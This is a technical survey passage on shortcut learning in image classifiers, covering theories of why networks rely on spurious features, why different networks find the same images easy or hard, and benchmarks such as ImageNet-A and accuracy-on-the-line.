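The two-input classifier could fit the minority only by using the core feature. An image network can also do so by memorising the minority images. Suppose there are 100 training examples, ten of them in the minority, and each of the 100 has a pattern of size 10 that no other example shares, like the exact arrangement of leaves in one photograph. The classifier has a separate weight for each pattern.

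Many sets of weights now fit all the examples. Gradient descent on the logistic loss moves a linear classifier towards the one with the largest margins relative to the size of its weights. This is the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights among those whose margins are all at least 1. It has a core weight of 0.30 and a spurious weight of 0.17. On a new minority example, whose private pattern did not appear in training, the core feature contributes $0.30$ and the spurious feature $-3 \times 0.17 = -0.51$. The classifier therefore gets every new minority example wrong, although it fits all 100 training examples. Its squared weights add up to 0.30, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only the core feature.

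Puli and colleagues (2023) identified this preference for large margins as a main cause of lasting reliance on shortcuts. They proposed training methods that control the margin, for example by penalising large outputs. Lim and colleagues argue that the margin can't be the only cause, and base their argument on the *neural tangent kernel*:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

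Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for image $x$, and $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ lists how much that output changes with each weight. The kernel measures how much a small training step on image $x'$ changes the output for image $x$. Its *eigenfunctions* are patterns of output across the images. Training corrects each pattern independently, at a speed set by its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. With a squared-error loss and a constant kernel, the error in pattern $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$. The two-input example has eigenvalues of 9.66 and 0.34. The first pattern depends almost entirely on the spurious feature, and the classifier learns it 29 times as fast as the second.

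Lim and colleagues analysed linear networks trained on data that form clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the spurious feature. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. They also keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres $\mu_k$ are at right angles to each other, the final weight in the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

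$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Take centres of length 1, a majority cluster with 45% of the data and a minority cluster with 5%. If the variance is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05. If it is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. The size of a cluster therefore matters much more when its members differ widely, as photographs do.

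This result uses squared error, which does not reward ever larger margins. Lim and colleagues also prove that training a linear network with the usual loss and a very strong penalty on large outputs brings it close to the same solution. Controlling the margin can therefore leave a shortcut in place.

Their test on a real convolutional network is less direct. They looked at a pretrained ResNet-18's test predictions on Waterbirds and CelebA, and defined by hand a "shortcut label" that matched those predictions better than the true label did. The shortcut label also fitted the leading patterns of the network's kernel better. This agrees with the theory but doesn't establish that the kernel caused the preference, because they chose the label by looking at what the network had learned, and a network's kernel can adapt to what the network learns.

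### What moves a network off a shortcut

Two networks can fit the same training images equally well and still differ in how much they rely on a shortcut. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at different learning rates until each network classified every training image correctly. In one dataset of handwritten digits, colour matched the class in 97.5% of the training images but was unrelated to it in the test images. Depending on the learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% for ResNet-18 and from 55.7% to 86.4% for ResNet-50, and it was generally higher at larger rates. The accuracy of a fully connected network varied by only about three percentage points.

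Their explanation continues the worked example. Early in training, a network follows the spurious feature and gets the minority wrong. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it makes these mistakes with high confidence. The ratio of minority loss to majority loss grows roughly as $k e^{\alpha k}$, where $k$ is the factor by which the outputs have grown and $\alpha$ is the original margin in the majority. In the two-input classifier, the minority accounts for about half of the total loss after ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1, but more than 95% after a single step at a rate of 1. With large steps, the minority images therefore produce large updates that disrupt the shortcut, whereas with small steps the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

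In ResNet-18, the peak share of the loss from minority images during training correlated closely with final accuracy. This doesn't establish cause, but the timing is also consistent with a causal link. When Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 over the first 1,000 steps, the network kept nearly all the benefit of the high rate.

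The evidence from photographs is more limited. Pixel attributions estimate how much each pixel influences a network's output. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, higher rates reduced the share of these attributions that fell on the background. These datasets have no labels for spurious features, so the researchers could not measure accuracy on minority images. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they used a transformer rather than a convolutional network.

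Random variation between batches may also help a network learn the core feature instead of a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) treat each training image as a player with two strategies: its gradient can mainly strengthen a part of the network that detects the core feature, or a part that detects the shortcut. The payoff is the fall in that image's loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. Under their assumptions, all images end up strengthening the shortcut when every step uses the full training set, but they end up strengthening the core feature when each step uses a small random batch. Noise in the images, however, strengthens the shortcut.

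The proof assumes that the two parts of the network already exist and are separate. Li, Gai and Zhang tested it with a fully connected network on coloured digits. After training on the full set at every step, the images' gradients still grouped by colour, whereas after training on batches of 128 they grouped by digit. Test accuracy was 97.1% with the full set and 98.1% with batches, but the test images had the same correlation as the training images, so the one-point difference is weak evidence about reliance on colour. Barsbey and colleagues' result is more relevant here because they used a convolutional network, ResNet-18. When they varied only the batch size, its accuracy on coloured digits ranged from 68.4% to 90.3%, almost as much variation as they got by changing the learning rate. However, smaller batches also mean more steps per pass through the data, so this does not isolate the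 effect of noise.

A third proposal concerns *weight decay*, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, assume that a network needs larger weights to fit the training data with a shortcut than with core features. Let $V_{\text{sc}}$ and $V_{\text{st}}$ be the sums of squared weights in the two cases. If weight decay of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the sum by about $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, the network leaves the shortcut after roughly

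$$T \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{sc}}}{V_{\text{st}}}$$

steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 0.1 and a tenfold difference between the sums, that is about 23,000 steps. Very weak decay should leave the network on the shortcut, and very strong decay should stop it from learning anything.

The assumption about size is doubtful. In the example with private patterns, the solution that relied on the shortcut had the smaller weights. Truong and Truong also reverse their assumption when they explain why networks reach the shortcut first.

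Truong and Truong's experiments give their theory mixed support. They put a coloured border around CIFAR-10 images, with a colour that matched the class in 95% of training images, and tested the networks on images without borders. ResNet-18 did best with medium decay, as predicted, reaching 78.1% accuracy, compared with 73.9% with weak decay and 74.7% with strong decay. But a smaller convolutional network did best with weak decay, and its timing did not follow the formula. The size of the weights did not predict accuracy either. In two versions of ResNet-18 that rescaled their features in different ways, the sum of squared weights fell by about two thirds from its peak, yet one version reached 78.1% accuracy and the other only 50.5%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every strength of decay. Truong and Truong attribute this to shortcut and core solutions that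 do not differ clearly in size, which limits their theory to cases where the two solutions do.

### Learning features unrelated to the label

All these explanations start from a feature that helps to predict the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, argue that networks also learn background features that carry no information about it. They model an image as

$$x = \sum_{j \in \text{core}} y\,z_j m_j + \sum_{j \in \text{background}} z_j m_j$$

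where each $m_j$ is a feature and $z_j$ is its strength, a random number between 0 and 1. The label changes the sign of the core features but has no effect on the background.

The cause is the step that replaces negative results with zero, which makes a unit in the network active for some images and inactive for others. Consider a unit that counts towards "waterbird". Each waterbird image that activates it pushes its weights towards the features in that image, and each landbird image that activates it pushes them away. Images that leave it inactive have no effect. Suppose the unit is active for 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, and that a cloudy sky has an average strength of 0.5 in both classes. If the classes are equally common, the net push on the unit's weight for sky is

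$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95 - 0.05) \times 0.5 = 0.225$$

The unit learns to respond to sky even though sky is equally common behind both kinds of bird. In a linear network, every unit responds to every image, so the opposing updates from the two kinds of bird cancel.

The unit works normally while the sky in the background stays the same, but its activity can fall if the background changes. If it falls to zero, the unit also stops passing on the evidence from the core features. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can reach almost zero error on the training distribution and still have a substantial error after such a shift. The shift in their model is severe because it reverses the sign of every background feature.

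To look for the effect in larger networks, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images and captions that performs well when the appearance of images changes. They trained new networks of the same design, including a convolutional one, to reproduce CLIP's internal features on a smaller set of images. The copies matched CLIP on familiar kinds of images, but on shifted test sets derived from ImageNet they gained only about half of its advantage over standard networks. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the gap, because any in CLIP's features should affect the original and the copy alike. But a copy could reproduce CLIP's features by using cues that go with them only in the smaller training set, which would be a new spurious correlation.

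### Predictions that separate the explanations

The learning-rate results for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 suggest that the outcome depends on the route training takes, not only on margins or the final balance of cluster sizes. Networks with perfect training accuracy differed by more than 20 points on the coloured digits. Stopping too early does not seem to be the reason, since Barsbey and colleagues found that further training barely changed test accuracy at either low or high learning rates. Puli and colleagues had suggested that large learning rates work by keeping networks away from the largest margin, which should make the majority and minority losses more equal. In two datasets of digits, however, the ratio of these losses was closer to one at low learning rates.

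Frequency alone does not determine which spurious features harm ResNet-18. In the stacked images, the network ignored the photographs of airplanes and cars whenever the core feature was easier, even though the photographs perfectly predicted the label. The kernel explanation is consistent with this result because eigenvalues depend on a feature's strength as well as its frequency. Lim and colleagues' claim that shortcuts persist under margin control has weaker support, because they demonstrated the effect on the decision boundary with a small fully connected network and points in a plane.

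Feature contamination makes the most distinctive prediction, that a convolutional network will learn the background even when it has no correlation with the label in the training data, and will lose accuracy when the background changes. In the two-input example, by contrast, a spurious feature that matches the label half the time gets a first gradient of zero, so a classifier trained on such data should ignore the background and lose no accuracy when it changes. Zhang and colleagues partly tested the prediction by adding red pixels, unrelated to the label, around CIFAR-10 images. Visualisations of the features that a ResNet learned from these images differed clearly in colour from those it learned from the originals. This supports the prediction that the network learns the background, but visualisations do not show how much accuracy it would lose if the red pixels changed.

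Testing the second half would require comparing the same objects before and after the background changes. A performance gap between groups of images would not be enough, because *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that networks can perform worse on one group than another, even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, simply because that group's images are more complex for them.

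## Why the same images are easy or hard for different networks

Networks with different architectures learn many of the same images early in training and misclassify many of the same images at the end, although an image that is hard for one network need not be hard for another. A shortcut that many networks learn would produce this overlap, but so would wrong labels, unusual photographs or similarities between the networks.

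### The overlap between networks

Kishida and Nakayama (2019), in *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, compared the easiest and hardest images across networks. They trained each network ten times, averaged the loss on every training image at a given stage of training, and called the tenth of the images with the lowest average easy and the tenth with the highest hard. The *matching rate* is the share of these images that two networks have in common. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so each network has about 128,000 easy ones. Two random sets of that size would have a matching rate of about 10%. Early in training, the rates were well above 10% for every pair among AlexNet (an eight-layer network from 2012), ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

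The sets of easy and hard images change during training. In three networks trained on CIFAR-10, only 13% to 24% of the images that were easy at the start were still among the easiest tenth at the end. Of the images that were hard at the start, 17% to 28% were still among the hardest tenth.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, measured how much of this order is due to chance. They trained ResNet-50 eight times from different random weights, stopped each run when it classified half of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images correctly, and counted how many runs got each image wrong. If each run had classified a random half correctly, about 5,000 images would have been right every time and another 5,000 wrong every time. The actual numbers were 252,186 and 248,551, together 39% of the training set. AlexNet also learned the images that ResNet-50 always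 classified correctly sooner than those it always got wrong. This result compares only the two extremes, so it doesn't show whether the networks learn the other images in a similar order.

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, compared the whole order in which different networks learn images. They trained many copies of each network and gave every image an accessibility score, the share of copies that classified it correctly, averaged over all stages of training. An image that every copy classifies correctly after the first tenth of training scores about 0.9. On ImageNet, the scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, although AlexNet's error rate was 45% and ResNet-50's was 24%. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could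 classify and then learned others.

### Error consistency

Two accurate networks get many of the same images right even if their errors are unrelated. *Error consistency*, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted from a measure of agreement between human raters, corrects for this. Two networks agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. With accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the agreement expected by chance is

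$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and error consistency compares it with the observed agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two networks each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68. Suppose they actually agree on 88, with both right on 74 and both wrong on 14. Then $\kappa = (0.88-0.68)/(1-0.68) = 0.625$. A $\kappa$ of 0 means the networks agree no more often than chance predicts, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

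Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, showed that for equally accurate networks, $\kappa$ can be interpreted as the share of images on which one network copies the other's result, with its results on the rest left to chance. The networks in the example agree as often as they would if one copied the other's result on 62.5% of the images and had an independent 80% chance of being right on each of the rest. When accuracies differ, $\kappa$ has a ceiling below 1. In a test by Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann that used silhouettes of objects, people averaged 75% accuracy and networks 54%, so $\kappa$ could not exceed 0.56 even if people failed only on images that the networks also got wrong.

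Geirhos and colleagues also used the conflict images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these, $\kappa$ was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the primate visual system. It averaged 0.33 between two people and was 0.07 between ResNet-50 and people. The highest value for any pair of networks in the study was 0.79, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in both depth and design.

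Small differences between such values mean little. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for $\kappa$ is about 0.2 wide. Two of the tests by Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used only 160 images. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed later comparisons of this kind, the gap between people and networks remained, but many of the reported differences between networks were not statistically significant.

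Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, used far more images, all 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. They trained 13 networks, most of them versions of ResNet-18 that differed in one respect, such as the optimiser, the learning rate or the order of the images. The networks' accuracies ranged from 66% to 71%, close enough to make $\kappa$ easy to interpret, and $\kappa$ was about 0.7. All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If their errors had been independent, all 13 would have been right on about 0.8% of the images and almost never all wrong.

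Meding and colleagues call the two groups "trivial" and "impossible", and argue that these images hide real differences between networks. When they removed both groups from the test set, $\kappa$ fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. The removal itself causes part of that fall. In the example with 100 images, removing the 88 on which the two networks agree would leave only the 12 on which they disagree, and $\kappa$ would be −1. Removing only the images on which all 13 networks agree has a weaker effect, but it still lowers $\kappa$. A value near zero on the remaining images is therefore weak evidence that the networks make independent decisions.

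### Shared architecture and training

If the overlap came from the networks' design or training, changing either should reduce it. In Meding and colleagues' experiment, replacing ResNet-18 with another architecture lowered $\kappa$ barely more than letting the graphics processor add numbers in an unpredictable order did.

They then tested 11 models chosen to be as different as possible. One was a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and compares them with each other instead of relying on convolutions. Another was CLIP, which learned from images and captions. The others included a network trained without labels, one that sees only small patches of the image, and one trained on images with altered textures. On 46.0% of the validation images, at most one model was wrong, and on another 11.5%, at most one was right. Models therefore do not all have to use convolutions to find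 many of the same images easy or hard.

Networks with the same architecture do not always learn images in the same order. Hacohen and colleagues trained 100 copies of a small convolutional network on artificial striped patterns whose classes differed in orientation and colour. The copies reached similar accuracy but learned the images in different orders. Their orders also differed when they were trained on photographs of small mammals with random labels, which the network could only memorise. On the correctly labelled photographs, the copies shared an order. A shared order therefore requires some regularity that connects the images to their labels.

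The data alone do not determine the order in which a model learns images. Hacohen and colleagues also trained AdaBoost, a method that adds one simple classifier at a time and gives more weight to examples that the earlier ones got wrong. On CIFAR-10, its learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of a convolutional network. The correlation fell to 0.05 when AdaBoost received features from the penultimate layer of a trained network instead of pixels. AdaBoost's reweighting may explain part of the difference, since gradient descent averages over all the images in a batch.

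### Wrong and ambiguous labels

If an image of a car is mislabelled "truck", every network that has learned what a car looks like will be marked wrong on it. Wrong labels should therefore produce images that all good networks fail on, but they can't explain why so many images are easy for all of them.

About 6% of ImageNet's validation images have label errors, according to an estimate that Meding and colleagues cite. Even if all of these were "impossible" images, meaning that all 13 networks got them wrong, they would make up less than half of the impossible images. Meding and colleagues also compared the distribution of difficulty with and without the suspected errors and found that the errors had only a minor effect on the number of impossible images.

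Networks also take longer to learn images with wrong labels. When Chatterjee and Zielinski gave random labels to half of ImageNet's training images, ResNet-50 learned the correctly labelled half much faster. In a training set with many errors, images a network learns late are therefore more likely to be mislabelled.

Ambiguous images are more common than mislabelled ones. A photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a cup, each with its own class, but ImageNet gives it only one label. Meding and colleagues showed eight people 300 validation images, 100 each from the trivial, impossible and intermediate groups. The networks averaged 64% accuracy on images where people saw a clear main category and 37% on the rest. The number of categories in an image had a correlation of −0.37 with accuracy, which accounts for about 14% of the variation, so most of the variation has other causes.

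### Typical images and gradient coherence

Some images resemble many others in their class. If most dogs in the training set are white and photographed from the front, the network can apply what it learns from them to another white dog facing the camera, but not to a black dog seen from behind. If this explanation is right, easy images should resemble each other, hard images should not, and an image's difficulty should depend on the rest of the training set.

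Kishida and Nakayama looked at the images and found the expected pattern. They also took pixel-by-pixel averages of 500 easy, 500 random and 500 hard horse pictures from CIFAR-10. The average of the hard pictures was the most uniform, as we would expect if the hard pictures varied most in pose and background.

Chatterjee and Zielinski measured similarity by its effect on training. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for image $i$, which gives the direction in which that image would move the network's weights, and let $\bar g$ be the average over $m$ images. Their measure of *gradient coherence* can be written as

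$$C = \frac{m\,\lVert \bar g\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert g_i\rVert^2}$$

The coherence equals 1 if the gradients are all at right angles, so that a small step for one image does not help the others, and $m$, the number of images, if the gradients are identical. For example, suppose four images each have a private feature and share a common one, all of the same strength. Each gradient has a component of 1 for each of its two features. In the average gradient, each private component shrinks to a quarter, while the common component stays at 1. The coherence is therefore $4 \times 1.25/2 = 2.5$, and the weight for the common feature grows four times as fast as any other.

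Chatterjee and Zielinski built an easy and a hard training set of 500,000 images each. At most three of the eight ResNet-50 runs had misclassified each easy image, and at least five had misclassified each hard one. Coherence was much higher for the easy set. A network trained on the easy set classified 71% of new easy images correctly, while one trained on the hard set classified only 17% of them correctly. This suggests that easy images are not merely clearer examples of their classes, because if they were, a network that had learned the hard images should have done much better on them.

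In another experiment, Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced half of ImageNet's images with random noise, which the network could fit only by memorising each image. With standard training, the network eventually fitted all the images. They then divided each batch into three parts and updated each weight by the median of the three average gradients, which suppresses any change that only one part supports. Trained this way, the network still learned the photographs well but did not learn the noise. This supports the claim that coherent gradients cause some images to be learned sooner, although a hard photograph has far more in common with other images than random noise does.

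Chatterjee and Zielinski also argue that difficulty is not a property of the image itself. They trained AlexNet separately on each of 500 very easy and 500 very hard images. It needed an average of 43.1 steps to fit an easy image and 40.8 to fit a hard one, a difference that was not statistically significant. But this test could hardly have found a difference in how recognisable the objects were, because a network trained on only one image can reduce the loss by raising the offset for the correct class, without recognising anything. The much lower accuracy of the network trained on hard images is better evidence that difficulty depends on the training set.

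People can often tell which photographs will be hard for a neural network. Meding and colleagues showed participants with no experience of machine learning pairs of images, one trivial and one impossible, and asked which would be easier for a network. They chose correctly 81.4% of the time, and the lowest individual score was 72%. In the experiment where people answered questions about each image, networks correctly classified an average of 61% of normally presented objects, but only 34% of those that people called very odd. People can still recognise an object in a photograph they find odd, so this fits with the low error consistency between people and networks.

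None of these results shows that the common features belong to the objects. If most ducks in a training set are on water, water is part of a typical duck photograph, and it makes the gradients more coherent just as the shape of the beak does. Typical images and shared shortcuts are therefore overlapping explanations, and measuring coherence cannot separate them.

### Shared shortcuts and the confusion score

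If networks rely on the same shortcuts, they should not only fail on the same images but also give the same wrong answers. An unusual image might lead ten networks to ten different wrong answers, but a cue associated with another class should lead them all to that class. Hacohen and colleagues found that 27 copies of ResNet-50 usually gave the same answer even when it was wrong. Shared shortcuts would produce this agreement, but so would a real resemblance between two classes, such as two breeds of dog.

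Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, separated errors on which networks converge from errors on which they do not. They trained a group of ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and averaged the networks' class probabilities for each test image. From the averages $\bar p_{t,k}$ for class $k$ after training pass $t$, they computed a *confusion score*:

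$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{10} \bar p_{t,k}(x)\log \bar p_{t,k}(x)\right)$$

The part in brackets is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. It is 0 if all the networks are certain of the same class, about 0.69 if the average is split evenly between two classes, and about 2.30 if it is spread evenly over all ten. An even split can arise because every network is undecided or because half the networks are sure of one class and half of the other. The score doesn't use the correct label, so an image can have a low score even though every network is wrong about it.

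Misclassified images with low scores often contained a cue from one other class. The networks classified planes above the sea as ships, and birds with spread wings against a blue sky as planes. Images with high scores often lacked clear features of their class, such as a plane with neither wings nor tail in view. They also tended to have properties that occur in several classes, such as the white backgrounds common among cars, ships, birds and deer. Şimşek and colleagues call these shared properties weak spurious correlations, because they don't indicate any single class.

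The evidence for these categories comes from looking at the images. Şimşek and colleagues did not remove the sea from behind a plane to see whether the networks then recognised it. Some low-score errors were cars mislabelled "truck", which the networks had classified correctly. In other errors, the networks classified dogs with pointed ears as cats. The ears are part of the dog, so this is a misleading resemblance between two animals and not a spurious background.

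The examples nevertheless suggest that both explanations can apply to the same image. Many of the misclassified planes above the sea also lacked distinctive features of a plane. The networks may have failed to recognise these planes because of their unusual appearance, and the sea may be why so many networks labelled them as ships.

### Hard images as a source of shortcuts

A shortcut can make images easy or hard for a network, and the difficulty of the training images can also determine whether the network learns a shortcut. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) trained a twenty-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ranked the images by its error early in training. They then drew a line through the centre of 100 images from one class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set) and trained a new network. To test it, they drew the same line on images from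 another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

When the 100 marked training images were the easiest in their class, almost none of the test images were misclassified in this way. When they were the hardest, the share was much higher, nearly 100% in some cases. Reliance on the line increased more than proportionally with the difficulty of the marked images. With easy images, the network used the line in the first few passes through the data but stopped later in training.

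The gradients in the two-input example suggest a reason. An image's update grows with the probability that the classifier gives the wrong label. Once the core features reduce that probability to 1%, the image contributes a fiftieth as much to the weight of a spurious feature as it would at 50%. An image with blurred or unusual core features keeps a high loss for longer, so it continues to strengthen any cue that helps classify it. As found earlier, a few marked images can be enough to create a spurious correlation, but the effect also depends on which images carry the mark.

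Mulchandani and Kim found a similar pattern in photographs. They trained a network on CelebA to distinguish men from women. In the training set, 10% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did, and the network often misclassified women with glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the images of men with glasses significantly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of the images of men with glasses, starting with the easiest, did not improve it.

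A cue can also change an image's rank. When the line on CIFAR-10 was a strong cue, almost all of the marked training images were in the easier half of the training set, and the network misclassified 58.0% of the marked test images. When the line was a weak cue, the marked training images were spread evenly between easy and hard, but the network still misclassified 13.8% of the marked test images. A network can therefore learn a harmful shortcut that doesn't affect the ranking, so the shared ranking can't be used to list the shortcuts that networks have learned.

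The strength of a cue affects how researchers can use difficulty to prevent shortcuts. If the cue is weak, removing the hardest images in each class removes the images with the cue that contribute most to the shortcut, and researchers don't need to know what the cue is. When the cue is strong, the hardest images are mostly those without it, which training needs most. On Waterbirds, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used the background labels to remove the hardest images from the majority groups only. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, while mean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. They also removed enough images to make the two classes equal in size, which may explain part of the improvement.

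### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

All the images in these comparisons came from existing datasets. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues instead collected images that one kind of network failed on, then tested other networks on them. The resulting test sets are ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 photographs of known classes, and ImageNet-O, which contains 2,000 photographs of unfamiliar ones.

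For ImageNet-A, the researchers downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each photograph and discarded the photograph if either classifier got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. For example, 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs passed this filter. The researchers then limited how often the same misclassification could appear, which left 1,452 photographs, and chose 80 clear ones by hand. They estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

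Ordinary classifiers reach at least 90% accuracy on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 reached 2.17%, and DenseNet-121, which was not used to choose the images, reached about 2%. If DenseNet-121's errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's, its accuracy should have been far higher. The new image sources can't account for most of the drop, since the filter removed nearly 90% of the dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist.

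ImageNet-O applies the same idea to detection. Hendrycks and colleagues searched a larger version of ImageNet for photographs of objects outside the standard 1,000 classes and kept those that ResNet-50 assigned to a known class with high confidence. They used the maximum softmax probability to separate these photographs from 10,000 familiar ones. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which summarises what share of the flagged images are really unfamiliar as the detector flags more images. Perfect detection gives 100%, and guessing gives the share of unfamiliar images in the mixture, here 2,000 out of 12,000, or 16.7%.

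| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on ImageNet-21K | 11.4% | 21.9% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6% | 19.5% |
| DeiT-small (vision transformer) | 19.0% | 20.9% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base (vision transformer) | 28.2% | 24.8% |

These networks date from 2021 or earlier, so the table does not show how well current models perform. ImageNet-21K contains about 14 million images in 21,000 classes. Some of these classes also appear in ImageNet-O, so the detection result for the network first trained on ImageNet-21K is probably too favourable. Res2Net is a variant of ResNet that processes patterns of several sizes within each layer.

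The selection explains why ResNet-50 scores so low, but not why other networks do. The filter had already discarded most of the photographs that ResNet-50 could classify, so an accuracy of 2% on ImageNet-A doesn't mean that a network misclassifies 98% of new photographs. Among networks that are equally accurate on ordinary photographs, the selection may also favour those whose errors overlap less with ResNet-50's. The vision transformers' advantage could therefore come partly from making different errors. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the images in ImageNet-O to defeat the maximum softmax probability and then tested only that score, so the results can't show whether a different score computed from the same network would detect them.

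The images in ImageNet-A are hard for several reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues report that networks associated snow with shovels, wood with nails and dumpsters with garbage trucks. Other errors had no obvious cue. For example, a network classified different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The researchers also trained ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 6,000 images, but its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%. If a few common shortcuts had caused most of the errors, this training should have helped to correct them. The result fits better with Chatterjee and Zielinski's finding that hard images have little in common with other images, even other hard ones.

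## How much spurious features matter when known classes look different

Most tests that expose shortcuts use images that researchers edited or selected for the purpose. Results on new photographs of known classes are more reassuring. Networks usually lose accuracy on these shifted inputs, but those that do best on familiar images also tend to do best on the shifted ones. If networks gained accuracy on familiar images mainly by exploiting cues that fail elsewhere, the ranking should often reverse. Researchers have therefore taken the stable ranking as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

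### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) collected the broadest evidence for this pattern, from more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on familiar images. They rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On these axes the points often lay close to a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

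| Training images | Shifted test images | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
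| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Longer training, more data or a different network size usually moved a model along the line rather than off it. Even methods without neural networks, such as nearest neighbours, followed the same line on CIFAR-10.2. The fit was loosest for wildlife camera images, where each location has its own background.

The slope shows how much of a gain in ordinary accuracy carries over to shifted images. Miller and colleagues explain it with a model of two equally common classes, whose features have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and random noise of size $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the mean by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and moves the mean a distance $\beta$ in a random direction. For a linear classifier, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

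$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}})\right| \leq \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The right-hand side is close to zero when there are many dimensions, so the slope is $\alpha/\gamma$. If the signal shrinks to 0.7 times its original strength and the noise stays the same, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy on familiar images has 91.9% accuracy on shifted ones, and one with 84.1% has 75.8%.

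The proof requires the random direction to be independent of the classifier. A spurious feature that reverses violates this condition because it changes the images in a direction the classifier depends on. Miller and colleagues note that the line can break down if someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the models, which is roughly how Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A.

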